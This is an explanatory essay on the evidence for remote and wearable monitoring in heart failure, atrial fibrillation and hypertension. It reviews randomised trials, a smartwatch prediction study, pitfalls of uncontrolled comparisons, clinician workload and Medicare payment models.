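A good detector can have a small effect on admissions because some patients are lost at each step from detection to treatment, and these losses compound. Suppose 100 patients would be admitted to hospital without intervention. If 67% trigger an alert, 76% of the alerts arrive and 60% of those get a proper response, 31 patients receive timely attention. If treatment then prevents half of their admissions, the system prevents about 15 of the 100 admissions. These figures come from different studies, so the calculation is only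 an illustration.

Small effects are also hard to detect. If 30% of patients would normally be hospitalised during a trial, researchers would need about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in that rate. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* (Kwaah, Olumuyide and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 randomised trials, the largest of which had 1,653 participants.

### Two decades of heart failure trials

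Researchers were testing remote monitoring long before people wore smartwatches. *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* covers the large American trials, and Spethmann and colleagues cover most of the others. The results below list the monitored group first.

| Trial | Patients | What was monitored, and who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | 1,653 | Patients answered questions on an automated phone line every day; clinicians reviewed the answers | Readmitted or dead within 180 days: 52.3% against 51.5% |
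| BEAT-HF | 1,437 | Weight, blood pressure and symptoms at home; nurses phoned | Readmitted within 180 days: 50.8% against 49.2% |
| TIM-HF2 | 1,538 | Daily home measurements; doctors and nurses on duty day and night | Deaths per 100 patient-years: 7.9 against 11.3 |
| IN-TIME | 664 | Implants sent data every day; nurses phoned about abnormal results | Deaths: 3.0% against 8.2% |
| CHAMPION | 550 | A pressure sensor in the lung artery; doctors adjusted drugs to the readings | 39% fewer heart failure admissions |

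Tele-HF is convincing evidence against a large benefit. Readmissions were 1.9 percentage points higher with monitoring, and the confidence interval ran from 3.0 points lower to 6.7 points higher. Patients in Tele-HF had to phone in every day, and many stopped. In BEAT-HF, only about half of the patients sent readings on most days.

An earlier German trial, TIM-HF, found no effect on deaths, but some patients seemed to benefit. Its researchers designed TIM-HF2 around those patients and enrolled only people who had been in hospital with heart failure in the past year. Running a new trial was the right way to test a pattern found after the fact. The difference in deaths in TIM-HF2 implies that monitoring 29 patients for a year prevents one death, but the trial's main result, days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions, only just reached significance (17.8 days with monitoring against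 24.2 without, P = 0.046).

Recent admission can't be the whole explanation, because Tele-HF also enrolled people who had just been in hospital. *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* attributes the success of TIM-HF2 to constant staffing, an agreed response plan and quick changes to treatment. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the trials differ in many other ways. In the review by Kwaah and colleagues, two of five trials in which clinicians contacted patients proactively reduced heart failure readmissions, compared with three of 16 in which they waited for a problem. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

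More contact doesn't guarantee fewer admissions either. A 2025 trial compared care delivered in the patient's home with follow-up by a care coordinator and found no benefit in heart failure readmissions (ConsultantLive, *MIGHTy-Heart Mobile Integrated Health Offers No Benefit in Heart Failure Readmissions*).

The number of hospital admissions can be a misleading measure of patients' health. In INH, a German trial with 715 patients, nurses phoned patients after they left hospital. Fewer of the patients they phoned died, but somewhat more were readmitted, so the combined result for deaths and readmissions showed no difference. A nurse who hears that a patient is getting worse may send them to hospital, and that admission could save their life. The IN-TIME trial also cut deaths without cutting heart failure admissions.

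Germany made telemonitoring part of standard care in 2021 for high-risk patients with a weakened heart. The rules require a monitoring centre to process each alert within 24 hours, and any need for treatment to reach the patient's own doctor within 48 hours. However, the evidence behind this policy is ageing. Only one of the 32 trials reviewed by Kwaah and colleagues recorded the use of SGLT2 inhibitors, which are now standard drugs for heart failure and leave fewer crises for monitoring to prevent.

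### A smartwatch that predicts trouble a week ahead

In March 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study of 217 people with heart failure who wore an Apple Watch for a median of 94.5 days. The study's model estimates peak oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise (abstract in University of Toronto, *New Publication from the McIntosh Lab*, 2026). Doctors use this measurement to judge how severe heart failure is, and they take it by having the patient exercise while breathing into a mask. The researchers trained the model on 154 patients and tested it on the other 63, for whom its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the exercise test.

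That is a strong correlation, but it mostly describes differences between people. Suppose patients' true values average 16 with a standard deviation of 5, in the usual units. With a correlation of 0.85, the best prediction would still have a typical error of 5 × √(1 − 0.85²), or 2.6. That is 16% of the average, more than the 10% fall the researchers treated as a warning. The warning can still work if each person's error stays the same from day to day, because the error then cancels out when their values are compared over time. A correlation across people doesn't show whether the error is that stable.

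Each 10% fall in a person's daily estimate was associated with 3.62 times the rate of unplanned health care (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 9.55). HospiMedica's *Wearable AI tool predicts hospitalization risk in heart failure* includes hospital admissions, emergency visits and intravenous diuretics in this care. These events occurred a median of 7.4 days after the first such fall.

The share of alerts that would be right depends on how common events are, as well as on the ratio of rates. If 1% of patients have an event in an ordinary week, about 3.6% would have one in a week following a 10% fall. The clinic would have to contact about 28 patients to reach one who was about to need urgent care.

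The researchers also tested a simpler version of the model, which needed fewer sensors, on people in All of Us, a large US research programme. The ratio was 1.32 (1.03 to 1.69), and the median gap was 21 days. At that ratio, the clinic would have to contact about 76 patients. This test supports the link between falling fitness and later trouble, but a signal this weak is of little use for deciding whom to call.

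Half of the events came within 7.4 days of the first warning. A German centre working to the 24- and 48-hour limits would usually have time to act, but a clinic that checks the data once a month would not. Healio's *AI platform with wearable sensor patch may predict HF rehospitalizations* (2020) describes a similar lead time in an earlier study of 100 patients at veterans' hospitals, 98% of them men, who wore a chest patch. The alerts came a median of 6.5 days before readmission.

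Apple supplied 200 iPhones and watches for the 2026 study, helped build its app and commented on the manuscript, but the researchers led the design and analysis. The study was observational, so it tested whether the watch could predict health problems, but not whether anyone could prevent them.

The design of LINK-HF2, a trial registered on MedPath, could show whether giving doctors alerts from a wearable sensor improves patients' health. Every patient wears the sensor, but doctors receive alerts for only one group. Because both groups have the device, any difference between them comes from using the information. CHAMPION used much the same design, with a pressure sensor in every patient. LINK-HF2 enrolled only 176 people and was meant to prepare for a larger trial, so it can't answer the question conclusively.

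### What a study without a control group can show

Also in 2026, Afnan Tariq, a cardiologist at the University of California, Irvine, presented the first patient results from a platform that gathers data from devices people already own. The Cardiovascular Business article *AI turns wearable device data into actionable insights for heart failure patients* reports that 71 patients used it for a total of 108 patient-years. Their rate of hospital admission for any reason was 0.11 per patient-year, or about 12 admissions in all. Tariq said "the math speaks very much for itself," comparing this rate with historical Medicare rates of 0.87 to 2 for heart failure.

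Most of the gap between the platform's admission rate and the Medicare rates must come from who the patients were. The platform's rate is 87% below even the lowest Medicare figure, and no randomised trial of heart failure monitoring has found a reduction close to that size. If the platform cut admissions by 39%, as CHAMPION's implant did, these patients would have had a rate of about 0.18 without it, still only a fifth of the lowest Medicare figure. Olsen (2026) reports in *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices* that owners of such devices tend to be healthier and wealthier than other people.

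The pilot showed that the system works technically. Although patients had no minimum wear time, median signal availability was 98%. This is a useful result for a first study and could justify a randomised trial.

Even a careful comparison can fail without random assignment:

- In PROACTIVE-HF, a trial of another implanted pressure sensor, researchers dropped the randomised control group after input from the FDA and compared the results with a target. *Seated pulmonary artery pressure management in patients with heart failure* gives a 12-month event rate of 0.36 against a target of 0.70. The six-month target came from earlier trials, and if drug treatment has improved since then, patients could beat such a target without the sensor.
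- Boehmer, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Novel Wearable Sensor on Heart Failure Rehospitalization*, did have a control group, whose doctors couldn't see the sensor data. Heart failure admissions over 90 days were 38% lower in the group whose doctors could. But the study did not assign patients to the groups at random, so they may have differed from the start.
- SMART-CARE, an Italian study of an AI-supported wearable, puts people in the monitored group if they are willing to wear the device. *Artificial intelligence-based remote monitoring for chronic heart failure* plans to adjust for age, illness and similar differences. Willingness is harder to adjust for, and in the cardiac exercise programme that Barua and colleagues studied, the people who wore their bands least also walked least.

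Patients who join a study just after a hospital stay are at their highest risk when they enrol. That risk usually falls afterwards even without monitoring, so comparing these patients with their own past will make almost any device look more effective than it is.

### Atrial fibrillation and stroke

In atrial fibrillation, blood can pool in the heart and clot, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, prevent most of these strokes in people diagnosed in the ordinary way, but they also cause bleeding. People whose arrhythmia only a device would find may have a lower risk of stroke, so they may benefit less from the drugs.

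The Danish LOOP trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2021, tested whether monitoring for atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. It enrolled about 6,000 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one risk factor for stroke, and a quarter of them received an implanted heart monitor. The monitors detected atrial fibrillation in 31.8% of this group, compared with 12.2% under usual care, and the monitored patients were more than twice as likely to start anticoagulants. Strokes or clots blocking other arteries occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05).

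STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial, invited half of about 28,000 people aged 75 or 76 to record their heart rhythm at home for two weeks. Only about half of those invited took part. After nearly seven years, 31.9% of the invited group had died or had a stroke, clot or serious bleed, compared with 33.0% of those not invited. The benefit is probably real but small, at about one fewer person with any of these outcomes for every 90 invited.

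The modest benefit of treatment seems to limit how much monitoring improves health. ARTESiA, a 2023 trial, enrolled about 4,000 people whose implants had recorded short, symptomless episodes of atrial fibrillation and gave them either the anticoagulant apixaban or aspirin. Compared with aspirin, apixaban prevented about five strokes or clots and caused about eight additional major bleeds for every 1,000 people treated for a year. Many patients would accept that trade-off because strokes are more often disabling than bleeds, but the net benefit is far from obvious.

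Watches find more cases of arrhythmia. In a trial at Amsterdam UMC, published in early 2026, researchers gave an Apple Watch to half of 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. After six months, doctors had diagnosed an arrhythmia in 21 people with a watch and five without one. The trial was far too small to measure an effect on strokes, since at a rate of 1% a year the whole group would have had about two in six months. The Apple Heart Study had no control group, so it couldn't show an effect on strokes either.

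Watches might be better than implants at singling out people with more to gain from treatment. An implant records episodes lasting minutes, while a watch checks the pulse now and then and alerts only after several irregular readings. A watch should therefore mostly catch people who spend longer in the abnormal rhythm, and their stroke risk is higher. This is plausible, but testing it would take a trial at least as large as LOOP. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening for atrial fibrillation.

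### Anxiety, workload and misplaced trust

Even accurate alerts can worry people. Jonathan Martin, a psychiatrist quoted in Berg's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*, describes patients with atrial fibrillation who worry when their watch reports an irregular rhythm. The worry raises their heart rate, which may prolong the episode, and they keep checking. He mostly sees this in people already prone to anxiety. A 2024 study in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* found that about one in five wearable users with atrial fibrillation responded to rhythm notifications with intense fear. The study wasn't randomised, and anxious people may be more likely to buy a watch.

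Each alert also takes a clinician's time. The French implants produced 1.33 alerts per patient a year. At that rate, a clinic with 500 patients would receive about 13 a week, most of them needing no change in treatment. Other systems produce more alerts. *Heart Failure Alert Duration and Time at Risk of Heart Failure* (Ledesma Oloriz, García Iglesias and colleagues, 2025) analysed 609 alerts from only 37 patients and described the false-positive rate as a barrier to using the algorithm. Biykem Bozkurt, a cardiologist at Baylor College of Medicine, told MDedge that one wearable heart failure monitor demanded "a lot of clinical time and effort", and called for a randomised study.

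Most clinics aren't set up to use wearable data. Berg reports a 2026 survey of more than 2,200 doctors in six countries, in which no more than 6% in any country had fully integrated the data into their work. Doctors cited false alerts, liability and workload. *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* (McNeal, 2026) reports survey results from 2020, 2022 and 2024 in which wearable use rose but few owners shared their data with a doctor. Olsen reports a different survey in which many adults shared theirs, so the true proportion is uncertain.

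Patients may assume that someone is watching their data. Aliasgar Chittalia, an internist quoted by Berg, warns that sending data to a hospital's patient portal doesn't mean anyone reviews it in real time. False reassurance is especially dangerous in heart failure. A third of the French admissions were not preceded by an alert, and a breathless patient who waits for one could miss the days when diuretics would have worked.

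Some wearers also trust unreliable measurements. Chittalia advises caution with calories burned, stress scores and detailed sleep stages. FIU News' *The higher your body fat percentage, the less accurate your smartwatch* (2026) reports that calorie estimates are less accurate for people with more body fat, many of whom may be using them to lose weight. In the British poll that Boxall cites, more than 60% of people searched online for answers about their data.

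The argument for using imperfect alerts is that they can reach many people. About 100 million American adults, nearly four in ten, own a smartwatch, according to FIU News, and many of them will not have their blood pressure checked this year. The argument is strongest for hypertension, because many drug trials have already shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks. To evaluate watches, researchers would therefore only need to find out how many people who get an alert end up being treated.

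As a rough estimate, Apple's feature would alert about 412 of every 1,000 owners with undiagnosed hypertension. If half of those alerted are diagnosed and take a drug that lowers their systolic pressure by 10 mmHg, their risk of major cardiovascular events falls by about a fifth. If 10% of those treated would otherwise have had such an event within ten years, treatment prevents about four events. The true figure is lower because some owners would have been diagnosed later anyway. The benefit to each owner is small, but the total across millions of watches would be large.

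The argument that watches reach people who don't see a doctor is much weaker for heart failure, because the patients who benefited in trials were already known to a hospital. An atrial fibrillation alert can lead to years on a drug that raises the risk of bleeding, so a mistaken or unimportant finding can do more harm than a false blood pressure alert, which takes a few minutes to check with a cuff. For all these conditions, watches reach people who can afford them, and the people least likely to see a doctor are often the least likely to own one.

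### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has long paid for remote monitoring whether or not the patient's health improves. A clinic can bill for supplying a device that sends readings on enough days of the month, and for the time staff spend on those readings. The device has to be a medical device under FDA rules, which excludes wellness features such as Google's Blood Pressure Trends.

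Two newer schemes tie some payment to results. The Ambulatory Specialty Model, which starts on 1 January 2027, is mandatory for certain specialists who treat heart failure or low back pain outside hospital. It aims to reduce avoidable admissions, and Tariq expects AI platforms to help with that. It doesn't pay for wearables directly, but a cardiologist whose income depends on fewer admissions has a reason to use only systems that reduce them. The voluntary ACCESS model, which Medicare announced in December 2025 and scheduled to start in July 2026, is more directly relevant to home monitoring. It pays organisations to manage conditions such as hypertension with technology, and pays in full only if enough patients reach measurable targets.

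Paying for outcomes is better than paying for data, but a payer, like an uncontrolled study, can mistake chance variation for improvement. Single readings from the watch in the section on precision have an error of 8 mmHg. In a group whose true pressures average 130 mmHg with a standard deviation of 16, people who enrol because of one reading of 150 have a true average of only about 146, so their next reading will be about 4 mmHg lower on average without any treatment. A scheme that rewards falls from the enrolment reading would pay for that drop unless it required several readings at the start or compared patients with a similar group who had not enrolled.
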